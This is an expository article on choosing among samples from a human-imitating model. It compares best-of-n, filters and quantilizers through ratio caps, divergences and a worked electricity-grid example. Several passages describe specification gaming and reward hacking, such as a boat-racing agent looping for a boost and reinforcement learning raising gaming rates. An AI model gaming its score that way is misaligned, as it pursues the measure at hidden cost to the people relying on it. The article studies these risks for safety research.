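# Selecting among samples from a model of human behaviour: best-of-n, filtering and quantilization

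## Drawing samples from an imitator and choosing among them

An imitator is a machine-learning model trained to predict and reproduce what people would do. Given a situation, such as a question or a half-finished document, it assigns a probability to each thing a person might write next, then draws its output at random according to those probabilities. A language model trained only on human text is an imitator. Because the draw is random, the same question can yield different answers, some better than others. Developers can therefore draw several samples, score them and keep a good one, without training the model further. However, the chosen sample is not typical of what a person would do, which matters to anyone who chose an imitator for its safety.

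### Why imitate, and why imitation alone falls short

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) models both the imitator and the person it copies (the demonstrator) as policies, which are rules for picking an action given everything that has happened so far. The demonstrators' policy is the human distribution, the true probabilities with which a trusted group of people would produce each output. A developer can't observe those probabilities directly and has only a finite record of what the people did. The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* sketches one way to collect such a record. The developer would put a group of happy, cooperative people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and audio, and log what they type. The developer would then fit a model to the group's keystrokes and freeze it once it is good enough.

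One reason to expect such a model to be fairly safe is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training works against that. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, start from this observation and rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion.

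One objection, from another forum post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, is that human decisions come out of a planning process, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations will probably learn to plan as well. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, the objector added that superhuman planning may be simpler to represent than human planning with its limits. The reply there was that a superhuman planner would do things that nobody in the house ever does, so the data would rule that hypothesis out early. The objector thought this a very good argument but was unsure how decisive it was, since a neural network might learn to plan before it learns the human limits on planning. The reply looks stronger for an ideal predictor that weighs every hypothesis than for a network partway through training. Even if the reply succeeds completely, the safety argument concerns what a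 good imitator usually does and gives no estimate of how often it does something no person would. That frequency starts to matter once somebody searches the outputs for exceptional ones.

The price of imitation is ability. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web, using about 6,000 recorded sessions of people doing the same. They expected demonstrations alone to take the model little beyond human performance. If judges compare a perfect imitator's answers with the demonstrators' own, they should prefer the imitator's half the time. (A model might do slightly better by leaving out some of the people's random slips.)

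Silver and Sutton (2025) argue more broadly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data cannot contain discoveries humans have not made. They suggest that a model trained on the human reasoning of a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms. *Just Imitate Humans?* relies on being able to run many copies of an imitator at faster than human speed. This would produce more human-level work, but it is less clear that the work would be better.

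Silver and Sutton favour reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain a reward. Their example is AlphaProof, which started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. A well-known defect of reinforcement learning is specification gaming, in which the system finds behaviour that scores highly but that its designers did not want. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason raised the rate of such behaviour by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open-source models.

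### Selection is a form of optimisation

WebGPT shows how well choosing among an imitator's samples can work. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 human judgments of which of two answers was better, and used most of them to train a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a number. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the log-odds that a human judge will prefer the first. They then drew 64 answers from the imitator and returned the one with the highest number. Judges preferred the selected answers to the imitator's unselected answers 68% of the time and to the human demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time, so selection alone was enough to do modestly better than the humans being imitated. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model did less well, and judges preferred its answers to the plain imitator's 58% of the time.

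Nakano and colleagues describe this selection as another way of "optimizing against the reward model", and they are right, even though it changes no weights in the imitator. The score is an imperfect measure of quality. The winner among 64 answers is likely to be good, but the score is also likely to overrate it, because both properties help an answer win. Drawing more samples strengthens both effects. With unlimited samples, the rule returns the highest-scoring output the imitator could produce, just as a maximiser restricted to those outputs would.

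Systems that maximise imperfect scores have long produced odd results. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that circled forever to hit a single boost instead of finishing the race, and simulated walkers, evolved for speed, that grew large legs and fell over. Any harm or loss that the score does not measure is called a hidden cost.

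Selection can still return only what the imitator has produced, so an output with zero probability under the imitator is never selected. This offers little protection when the imitator is a language model, because it gives some tiny probability to almost any text.

### Best-of-n, filters and quantilizers

Suppose the managers of an electricity grid want a plan to cut running costs, and they score each plan by its forecast saving. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume there are only four possible plans. The last three columns give the probability that each plan is selected from the imitator's samples.

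| Plan | Score | People | Imitator | Best-of-2 | Filter (score 6 or more) | Quantilizer (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| D | 9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

**Best-of-n** draws n samples and returns the one with the highest score. With two draws, it returns plan D whenever at least one of them is D, which has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. It returns plan A only if both draws are A, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16.

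A **filter** draws samples until one passes a test. Its acceptance rate, p, is the share of samples that pass. Here the test is a score of at least 6, so p = 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and the filter needs 3.3 draws on average. Plans C and D keep their original proportion of two to one, because the filter accepts any plan that passes. Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. For example, Nakano and colleagues call their best-of-64 procedure "rejection sampling", a name that would fit a filter better.

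A **quantilizer** returns a random draw from the top fraction q of the distribution, ranked by score. With q = 0.2, it collects probability from the top of the ranking down until the total reaches 0.20. Plan D supplies 0.10, and half of plan C's share supplies the other 0.10. Dividing both by 0.2 gives each plan a probability of 0.50. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the imitator, as Carey notes, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser over the outputs the imitator can produce. A developer who cannot list every output can approximate the rule by drawing 100 samples, ranking them, and returning one of the best 20 at random.

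A filter and a quantilizer can behave alike in one situation and differently in another. The filter's required score is fixed, so it may reject almost every sample when a question is hard. The quantilizer accepts a fixed share of the samples, so its required score varies with how well they score.

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015 as an alternative to the expected utility maximizer, an idealized agent that always takes the action with the best expected result by its own measure. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead draws an action from the top of some distribution over actions. *New paper* suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform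 them, which would make the agent a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

Her proposal also gives a precise form to satisficing, the older idea of settling for a result that is good enough. A plain satisficer could build a maximiser and hand it the job, since that is a very effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer over human actions would seldom do this, provided people seldom do.

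Ranking 100 samples from a language model is easy, so LessWrong's short reference entry *Quantilization* seems too pessimistic about the procedure when it describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The difficulty lies in the distribution the samples come from, and MIRI warned that the method depends strongly on it.

### Three distributions and two measures of distance

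The table contains three kinds of distribution. H(x) is the probability that the people produce output x, M(x) is the probability that the imitator does, and S(x) is the probability that x comes out after selection. The base distribution is the one the samples come from before selection. In theorems about quantilizers, it is often H. In practice it is M, because a developer can draw as many samples as needed from a model but only a few from people.

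The ratio cap is the largest factor by which selection can raise any output's probability above its base probability. It equals the maximum of S(x)/M(x) over all x. The quantilizer in the table raises the probability of plan D from 0.10 to 0.50, a factor of 5, and that of plan C from 0.20 to 0.50, a factor of 2.5, so its cap is 5, or 1/q. Carey restates Taylor's result that a quantilizer's cap never exceeds 1/q, and the expected hidden cost can grow by at most the same factor.

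KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is an average where the ratio cap is a maximum. Take the logarithm of the ratio S(x)/M(x) for each output, then average these logarithms, weighting each output by its probability under the first distribution named:

KL(S‖M) = Σ S(x) ln[S(x)/M(x)]

For the same quantilizer this is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 2.5, or about 0.80 + 0.46 = 1.26 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A divergence of zero means the two distributions are identical. The order of the distributions matters. KL(M‖S) is infinite here because the imitator sometimes writes plan A and the quantilizer never does.

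Developers also use KL divergence to restrain reinforcement learning. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive base model, which is an imitator.

Both calculations compare the selected output with the imitator, not with the people it imitates. Those people write plan D with probability 0.05, so the quantilizer is ten times as likely as they are to produce it. The imitator's error contributes a factor of 2 and selection contributes a factor of 5.

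### A disaster once in a million plans

Serious harms are usually far too rare to show up in a table of four rows. Suppose one in a million people who write a plan for the grid writes a disastrous one, which would black out the country for weeks. The imitator is accurate in almost every respect, but one in ten thousand of its plans is disastrous. The harm rate, the probability that one sample is seriously harmful, is 10⁻⁶ for the people and 10⁻⁴ for the imitator. The score is still the forecast saving, and blackouts do not affect it.

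An error of this size is hard to find. If people's true rate of disastrous plans is one in a million, a training record as large as WebGPT's 6,000 demonstrations would contain 0.006 of them on average, so almost certainly none. But if the true rate were one in ten thousand, the record would still contain none about 55% of the time, so it is hard to tell the two rates apart from the record. The KL divergence is also small. If plans are classed only as disastrous or not, KL(M‖H) is about 0.00036 nats, even though the ratio M/H for disastrous plans is 100.

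When a score ignores blackouts, disastrous plans can fall anywhere in the ranking. If their savings are distributed like those of harmless plans, selection leaves the harm rate at one in ten thousand. But they may well score higher, because closing the reserve power stations that prevent blackouts would save a great deal of money. In the worst case, every disastrous plan outranks every harmless one, and selection multiplies the imitator's harm rate by as much as the ratio cap allows.

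## How far one selection moves the output away from the imitator

The ratio cap depends on the selection rule, but it is at most n for any rule that picks one of n samples, whatever the score measures.

### Any choice among n samples

Let A be any set of outputs, such as all the disastrous plans for the electricity grid. The selected output can belong to A only if at least one of the n samples does, and the chance of that is no more than the n separate chances added together (the union bound):

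S(A) ≤ P(at least one sample is in A) ≤ n × M(A)

Since A may contain a single output, no output's probability rises more than n-fold. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) studies rules that pick among n samples in any way, and the bound covers all of them. Suppose one in ten thousand of the imitator's plans is disastrous, and a saboteur reads 100 plans and picks a disastrous one whenever there is one. The saboteur then picks a disastrous plan with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 0.995%, which is 99.5 times the imitator's own rate and just under the limit of 100.

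The bound requires each sample, taken alone, to follow the imitator's distribution. It would fail if a developer showed the imitator its earlier plans and asked for something better, because the later samples would then come from a different distribution. The bound also covers only one selection, and the factors can multiply when a developer selects repeatedly.

A selector can use nearly all of this allowance. Suppose the target is a distribution S whose probabilities never exceed R times those of the imitator's distribution M. Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951, accepts each sample x with probability S(x)/(R × M(x)), and the accepted samples follow S exactly. Each sample has a 1/R chance of acceptance, so the chance that all n fail is at most e^(−n/R). For R = 100, a batch of 461 samples contains an accepted sample 99% of the time. Block and Polyanskiy proved that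 this method is essentially the best possible. With n samples, a selector who knows the target can closely match any distribution whose cap R is a few times smaller than n, but can never exactly match one whose cap is larger than n.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n looks only at the ranking. Call an output's percentile u the share of the imitator's samples that score below it. If scores vary so finely that ties never happen, an ordinary sample is equally likely to land at any percentile between 0 and 1. The best of n samples falls below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

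n × u^(n−1)

An ordinary sample has density 1 everywhere, so this expression is also the ratio S/M for outputs at percentile u. With n = 100, the ratio is 100 at the very top of the ranking, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. At the median it is about 10⁻²⁸. Selection makes outputs above roughly the 95.5th percentile more likely and all others less likely.

Real outputs come in discrete pieces, and then the exact probability of selecting x is F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ. Here F(x) is the share of samples that score at or below x, and F⁻(x) is the share that score strictly below it. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use these ranks to write the ratio S(x)/M(x) as a sum of n terms:

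F^(n−1) + F^(n−2)F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(n−1)

No term exceeds 1, so the sum cannot exceed n. For plan D in the grid example with n = 2, the sum is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, which matches the rise from 0.10 to 0.19. A developer can estimate both ranks by counting samples. Many companies can use a model only through an interface that returns text without probabilities, and they can still work out how much more likely best-of-n has made a given answer.

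If percentiles are continuous again, the KL divergence is

KL(S‖M) = ∫ n u^(n−1) ln[n u^(n−1)] du = ln n + (n−1) × E[ln u]

E[ln u] is the average of ln u for the best of n samples. Integration by parts gives −1/n, so

KL(S‖M) = ln n − (n−1)/n

The first term is the logarithm of the cap. The second approaches 1 as n grows. It appears because most winners lie slightly below the top of the ranking, where the ratio is smaller. A tenfold increase in n multiplies the cap by ten and adds about 2.3 nats.

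| n | Ratio cap | KL (nats) | Win rate by score | Ceiling on average score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% | 1.7 |
| 64 | 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.21 | 99.99% | 4.1 |

The win rate is the chance that the selected output outscores a fresh sample from the imitator, counting ties as half. It is also the selected output's average percentile among the imitator's outputs. Without ties, the win rate of best-of-n is n/(n+1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The n candidates and the fresh sample are all drawn from the imitator, so each is equally likely to score highest, and the fresh sample wins with probability 1/(n+1). Ties between samples reduce the win rate, and the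 paper proves that best-of-n can never exceed n/(n+1).

This calculation counts a win whenever the selected answer has the higher score. WebGPT's best-of-64 answers should have scored higher than fresh ones 98.5% of the time under its reward model, but human judges preferred them 68% of the time. Some of the difference comes from disagreement among the judges, which would have kept even a perfect score below 98.5% with people, and the rest comes from error in the score.

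The last column is in standard deviations of the imitator's scores and comes from *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024). If the scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, a selection rule with a given KL divergence from the imitator can raise the average score by at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations. For normally distributed scores, the actual gain is 2.5 standard deviations for best-of-100 and 3.9 for best-of-10,000. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 therefore raises the average gain by about half but multiplies the worst-case increase in harm by a hundred. I think this is the most useful fact about large n, and it is a reason to stop at a smaller n.

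Mroueh also bounds the effect of errors in the score. If the score is never wrong by more than ε on any output, the gain in real quality differs from the gain in score by less than 2ε. A small ε is hard to guarantee. In the grid example, a forecast saving that ignores blackouts is wrong by the whole cost of a blackout, which makes ε too large for the bound to be useful.

### Where the KL formula overstates the move

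Beirami and colleagues showed that ln n − (n−1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the model it samples from, and sometimes a very loose one. Many papers on best-of-n, including WebGPT, treated it as the exact value.

Their example is a fair coin whose heads score higher than its tails. Best-of-n returns tails only if every toss is tails, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the output is almost always heads, and the KL divergence approaches ln 2 (0.693 nats) from below. At n = 10, the true divergence is 0.685 nats, but the formula gives 1.40. At n = 100, the formula gives 3.62, and its value keeps growing with n.

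The mistake is to treat the percentile as continuous. Each output actually occupies a block of percentiles as wide as its probability (heads fills the block from 0.5 to 1), and selection multiplies the probability of everything in the block by the same factor. The formula treats this factor as varying within the block, which makes the calculated distance too large.

If every output is rare, the blocks are narrow and the error is small. Beirami and colleagues proved that when no output has probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. It is therefore nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1, which roughly means that n samples are unlikely to include a repeat. For best-of-64, the error is below 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above about one in 800,000. Long answers will usually meet this condition easily, but short ones may not. When Beirami and colleagues asked the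 language model Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula was already noticeably too high at n = 20.

A developer who wants a more accurate estimate of the KL divergence can compute one from the imitator's probability for the output that best-of-n selected. On average, this estimate is conjectured never to fall below the true KL divergence. The conjecture is unproven, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated tests.

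Overestimating the distance at least errs on the side of caution, but it has also made best-of-n look worse than it is in published graphs of win rate against KL divergence. In a more worrying example from the same paper, an imitator has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has probability 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100 the true KL divergence is only about 1.4 nats, because selection mostly returns the second-best output, which is common. Yet the probability of the rare top output has already risen by a factor of 99.5. The KL divergence climbs steeply only once n is in the thousands and selection starts to return that output regularly.

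### From the average ratio to the largest

Rényi divergences form a family that connects the KL divergence to the ratio cap. The member of order α is

D_α(S‖M) = 1/(α−1) × ln Σ S(x)^α M(x)^(1−α)

A higher order α gives more weight to outputs with large ratios. The formula becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α approaches infinity. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) uses that logarithm as its definition of the divergence of order infinity.

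Mroueh worked out the whole family for best-of-n. The calculation replaces the sum with an integral of the density n u^(n−1) raised to the power α, and that integral equals n^α/(α(n−1)+1). So the divergence of order α is at most

1/(α−1) × ln[n^α/(α(n−1)+1)]

For best-of-100 this gives 3.92 nats at order 2 and 4.35 at order 10, and it approaches ln 100 = 4.61 as the order grows. The KL value is 3.62, so all these figures lie within about one nat of each other. For large n, adding 1 to the formula's KL value and taking the exponential gives a close estimate of the cap for best-of-n. This works only because the selection rule is known. In general, a small KL divergence is compatible with a very large ratio for a rare output, so a limit on KL protects less than a limit on the ratio.

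Mroueh also extends the KL bound to scores with ties and to infinite sets of outputs, and shows that the formula is exact when every output has a different score and scores vary continuously.

### Filters

The outputs that pass a filter must account for all the probability, so each one's share grows by the same factor:

S(x) = M(x)/p

The ratio cap is therefore 1/p. The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio, which is the same for every accepted output, so it is ln(1/p), as *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) also derives. A filter needs 1/p draws on average, so here too the cap equals the expected number of samples.

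Filters vary widely in strength. One that passes 90% of samples has a cap of 1.11 and a KL divergence of 0.105 nats, so it is weaker than best-of-2. One that passes 1 sample in 10,000 has a cap of 10,000 and a KL divergence of 9.2 nats. If that filter passed exactly the disastrous plans in the grid example, every accepted plan would black out the country.

The same filter can accept most samples in one situation and almost none in another. Suppose it accepts only plans that save at least 5%. For a badly run grid, nine plans in ten might pass. For a grid that is already efficient, there are hardly any legitimate ways to save that much, so only 1 plan in 10,000 might pass, and it may do so only because it contains an arithmetical error or closes the reserve power stations.

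An average KL divergence can hide the collapse. If 99 grids in 100 are easy and one is hard, the average is 0.99 × 0.105 + 0.01 × 9.2, or about 0.20 nats. That is about the same as for best-of-2, but the cap for best-of-2 is 2, while the filter's cap on the hard grid is 10,000.

A developer can use the number of draws to estimate how far a filter moves the output from the imitator. Beirami and colleagues found that if a filter accepts its kth sample, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k−1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence between the filtered output and the imitator. Acceptance on the first draw gives an estimate of 0, on the tenth 2.8 nats and on the thousandth 7.5 nats. A single estimate is noisy, but a developer who logs the count for every question will soon see which questions require many draws.

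The simplest protection is to stop after a fixed number of draws. With a limit of n, the union bound applies again, so no output's probability can be more than n times its probability under the imitator, however hard the question. The developer must decide what to do when nothing passes, such as declining to answer or returning an unfiltered sample.

Another option is to let failures through occasionally. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) analyses a filter that accepts any text with probability at least ε, and shows that the filtered model's total loss in predicting a document rises by at most ln(1/ε). This minimum also limits the ratio, because the overall acceptance rate cannot fall below ε and so the cap cannot exceed 1/ε. But on hard questions, where few samples pass the test, most accepted outputs will be failures. With ε = 1% and a test that 1 sample in 10,000 passes,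 about 99% of the accepted outputs will have failed. That would be unacceptable for some uses, though for others it may be reasonable when good answers are too rare to trust.

### Quantilizers compared with best-of-n

The same reasoning applies to a quantilizer, with q in place of p. Outputs in the top fraction q become 1/q times as likely, so the ratio cap is 1/q and the KL divergence is ln(1/q).

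These figures are upper limits when outputs are discrete, because the output on the boundary may get only part of the increase. In the four-plan example, plan C straddled the boundary, so the KL divergence was 1.26 nats rather than ln 5 = 1.61.

The table compares best-of-100 with a 1% quantilizer because they have the same ratio cap. It also includes a 2% quantilizer, which matches best-of-100 on average percentile.

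| Rule | Ratio cap | KL (nats) | Mean percentile | Chance of an output below the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.6 | 99.0 | 37% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 100 | 4.6 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 2% | 50 | 3.9 | 99.0 | 50% |

The 1% quantilizer moves further from the imitator on average than best-of-100 does, and its outputs have a better average percentile. Best-of-100 reaches its maximum ratio only at the top of the ranking. More than a third of the time, none of its 100 samples is in the top 1%, so it returns something below that.

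At equal average percentile, best-of-n has a lower KL divergence than a quantilizer but a higher ratio cap. For example, best-of-100 has a slightly lower KL divergence than the 2% quantilizer, but twice the ratio cap. A quantilizer's average percentile is 1 − q/2, so it matches best-of-n when q = 2/(n+1), and its cap is then (n+1)/2. No rule with that cap can reach a higher average percentile, because the maximum comes from applying the full ratio to the highest-scoring outputs and working downwards until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

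Whether best-of-100 or the 2% quantilizer is safer for the grid depends on where the disastrous plans rank. If they outrank every harmless plan, best-of-100 selects a disastrous plan 0.995% of the time and the quantilizer does so 0.5% of the time. If they are spread evenly through the top 2% of plans, best-of-100 is safer, because its rate falls to 0.43% while the quantilizer's stays at 0.5%. A developer who doesn't know where the disastrous plans rank can rely only on the worst case, which favours the quantilizer.

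The quantilizer also handles additional samples better than best-of-n does. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrive at the same rule under another name while looking for a version of best-of-n that resists exploitation of errors in the score, and they also approximate it by ranking a batch of samples. With 100 samples and q = 1%, the top fraction is a single sample, so the procedure is the same as best-of-100. With 1,000 samples it picks among the top ten and the mean percentile rises to 99.45, and with 10,000 it is 99.495. The ratio cap stays at 100 in all three cases, whereas under best-of-n every extra sample raises it, so a developer who buys more computing power gets more optimisation whether or not they want it.

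Sriraman and Block use the ratio cap to bound the effect of errors in the score. If the score and true quality disagree with probability ε about which of two ordinary samples is better, the true win rate of a rule with ratio cap R differs from its win rate by score by at most R × ε. If ε is 0.1%, best-of-100's true win rate could be up to 10 percentage points lower than its win rate by score. If ε is 1%, the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. For a quantilizer, the bound is ε/q, however many samples the developer draws.

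### How good a trade best-of-n makes

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which distribution gives the highest win rate for a given KL divergence from the base model. The question amounts to maximising the average percentile minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. This is the objective that developers commonly use in reinforcement learning from human preferences, except that the output's percentile replaces its raw score. The solution multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its percentile:

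S(x) ∝ M(x) × e^(cu)

The constant c is larger when the rule may move further from the base model.

Best-of-n comes very close to this optimum. The difference is largest at n = 2, where the KL divergence is 0.193 nats. Best-of-2 has a win rate of 66.7%, and the best possible at that distance is about 67.6%. For larger n the two distributions become nearly identical, since u^(n−1) falls away from the top of the ranking almost exactly as an exponential does. Gui and colleagues therefore call best-of-n "essentially optimal", and for their question this is right. Beirami and colleagues likewise found, in small worked examples, that best-of-n gives a better trade between win rate and KL divergence than a filter does. (They also point out that a filter raises the score more for the same number of samples, which fits the comparison between best-of-100 and the top 1%.)

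The result has limited relevance to safety. It does not help a developer choose n, because best-of-2 and best-of-10,000 are each close to optimal for their distance from the imitator. It also depends on measuring distance by KL. If the developer limits the ratio cap instead, the quantilizer is optimal, and best-of-n needs about twice the cap to reach the same win rate.

Gui and colleagues themselves doubt that the KL divergence captures what people care about, and warn that two models at the same distance from the base model may behave in radically different ways. They trained versions of a small language model, Pythia-2.8b, on dialogue and summarisation by several methods. Some versions with high win rates wrote answers nearly twice as long as the original's, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect large differences in length. It could easily fail to reflect a rare kind of harm too,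 since that is less obvious than length.

A win rate measures how often an output loses, but not how badly. Sriraman and Block proved that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, even when the score contains errors. But they also proved that the score can rank almost every pair of samples correctly while the loss in average true quality is arbitrarily large. The grid shows how this could happen. In the worst case, best-of-100 raises the share of disastrous plans from 0.01% to 0.995%. Each disastrous plan counts as only one lost comparison, so the true win rate falls from about 99% to about 98%, roughly the difference that Gui and colleagues treat as negligible.

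## What a quantilizer guarantees when the human distribution is exact

If the imitator has no errors, so that M(x) = H(x) for every output x, a single sample from the model is exactly as safe as a sample from the people. Only selection can make the output more harmful, and the ratio cap directly limits expected harm.

### The cost bound

Let c(x) be the hidden cost of output x. If the harm depends partly on luck, c(x) is the average harm over the possible outcomes of acting on x. Taylor's theorem assumes nothing about this cost except that it is never negative, so an output can be worse than its score suggests but never better.

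A quantilizer gives each output at most 1/q times its human probability, so S(x) ≤ H(x)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(x) preserves the inequality because c(x) is not negative. Adding up over all outputs gives

Σ S(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ H(x)c(x)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost when people act. As MIRI summarised the result, a random draw from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of an ordinary draw, and one from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

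The proof holds for any score, even one designed carelessly or maliciously. The developer also doesn't need to know which outputs are costly, only that the average hidden cost of people's outputs would still be tolerable if multiplied by 1/q.

For best-of-n, the union bound gives S(x) ≤ n × H(x), so the same proof works with n in place of 1/q. The proof also works for a quantilizer that draws a finite batch of N samples and returns one of the best qN at random. Output x appears N × H(x) times in the batch on average, and each appearance has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being returned, so the probability of returning x is again at most H(x)/q. A small batch lowers the average score but does not weaken the guarantee.

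In the grid example, one in a million people writes a disastrous plan. If c(x) is 1 for disastrous plans and 0 for all others, the expected cost is the harm rate. Both best-of-100 and a 1% quantilizer therefore return a disastrous plan with probability at most one in ten thousand. If a blackout costs $10 billion, the average hidden cost is $10,000 for a plan written by a person and at most $1 million for a selected plan.

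Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much selection raises the forecast saving. If k is the people's average hidden cost, the quantilizer guarantees an average value of at least its average score minus k/q, and the developer can choose q to maximize this guarantee. When scores vary continuously, the best q accepts the plans that score above a threshold t, chosen so that the average of max(score − t, 0) over the people's plans equals k. The guaranteed value is then t.

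The table applies this rule to forecast savings that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1 million. Values are relative to the people's average forecast saving.

| People's average hidden cost | Best q | Guarantee from quantilizing | Guarantee from imitating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.6% | $1.94 million | −$0.01 million |
| $100,000 | 18% | $0.90 million | −$0.10 million |
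| $1 million | 82% | −$0.90 million | −$1.00 million |

In the running example, a quantilizer with a cap of about 38 gives the best guarantee. If the people's average hidden cost is as large as the spread in savings, selecting gains little. Imitation is best when the people's average score is within k of their lowest score, because selection then can't raise the score enough to outweigh the possible increase in hidden cost.

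### Why no other rule offers a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that no rule with the same worst-case cost achieves a higher average score than a quantilizer. An adversary who sees the selection rule can assign the hidden costs in any way that keeps people's average cost at k. The adversary finds the output x* whose probability the rule has raised by the largest factor, R, and gives it a cost of k/H(x*) and every other output a cost of zero. People's average cost is then k. The rule produces x* R times as often as people do, so its average cost is R × k.

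This matches the upper bound from the previous proof, so any rule's worst-case harm is exactly k times its ratio cap. A developer who will tolerate harm of at most k/q must therefore keep every ratio at or below 1/q. Within that limit, the quantilizer has the highest average score because it gives the full ratio to the top-scoring outputs first.

In the four-plan example, best-of-5 applied to the people's own plans returns plan D 22.6% of the time, about 4.5 times as often as people write it, and the average score is 6.2. A quantilizer with the same ratio cap returns plan D equally often and plan C the rest of the time, for an average of 6.7. Best-of-5 returns plan A or B 24% of the time, which lowers the average score without improving the worst case.

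Randomness is essential to the guarantee. A rule that always returns the same output has a ratio of 1/H(x), which is very large when there are many possible outputs and each is rare. Even a moderate-sounding rule, such as always returning the plan at the 95th percentile, would fail for this reason. Carey makes the same criticism of methods that pick the one action with the highest weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour. As the possible actions approach a continuum, the probability of each one approaches zero and the worst-case loss grows without limit.

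### Where the harmful outputs rank

Selection multiplies the harm rate by the full ratio cap only if harmful outputs have the very highest scores. Suppose the savings from ordinary plans and from disastrous plans are both normally distributed, with the same spread but different averages. The table gives the harm rate after selection by a 1% quantilizer, from a starting rate of one in a million.

| Average saving of disastrous plans compared with others | Factor | Harm rate |
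|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation lower | 0.04 | 1 in 23 million |
| The same | 1 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 standard deviation higher | 9 | 1 in 108,000 |
| 2 standard deviations higher | 37 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 3 standard deviations higher | 75 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Higher than every other plan | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

Selection can make the output safer than the plans people would produce themselves if harmful plans happen to score lower. That is unlikely for the grid, where closing reserve stations saves money. If harmful plans score even one standard deviation higher on average, selection multiplies the harm rate by nine.

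Selection may also bring little real benefit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a filter that accepts only outputs above a required score, where each score is the output's true value plus an independent error. If very large errors are much more common than very large true values (the error is "heavy-tailed"), an extreme score usually comes from an extreme error. As the required score rises, the average true value of the accepted outputs then falls back to that of unselected ones. If large errors are rare enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted outputs instead grows without limit.

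Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails by scoring 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests, but does not prove, that large errors are rare. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error and true value are independent in practice. They are not independent in the grid example, because closing a reserve station both makes the forecast too optimistic and causes the harm. Selection could then leave the managers worse off than an ordinary plan would.

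The choice of q can matter as much as the score. Suppose one human plan in 10,000 closes the reserve stations and scores higher than all the others, the rest of the top 5% are excellent, and everything below is mediocre. With q = 50%, the quantilizer picks a mediocre plan nine times in ten. With q = 5%, it nearly always picks an excellent plan and picks a harmful one 0.2% of the time. With q = 0.01%, it always picks a harmful plan. Taylor's bound holds in all three cases, but at q = 0.01% it allows the harm rate to rise by a factor of 10,000, here from 0.01% to 100%.

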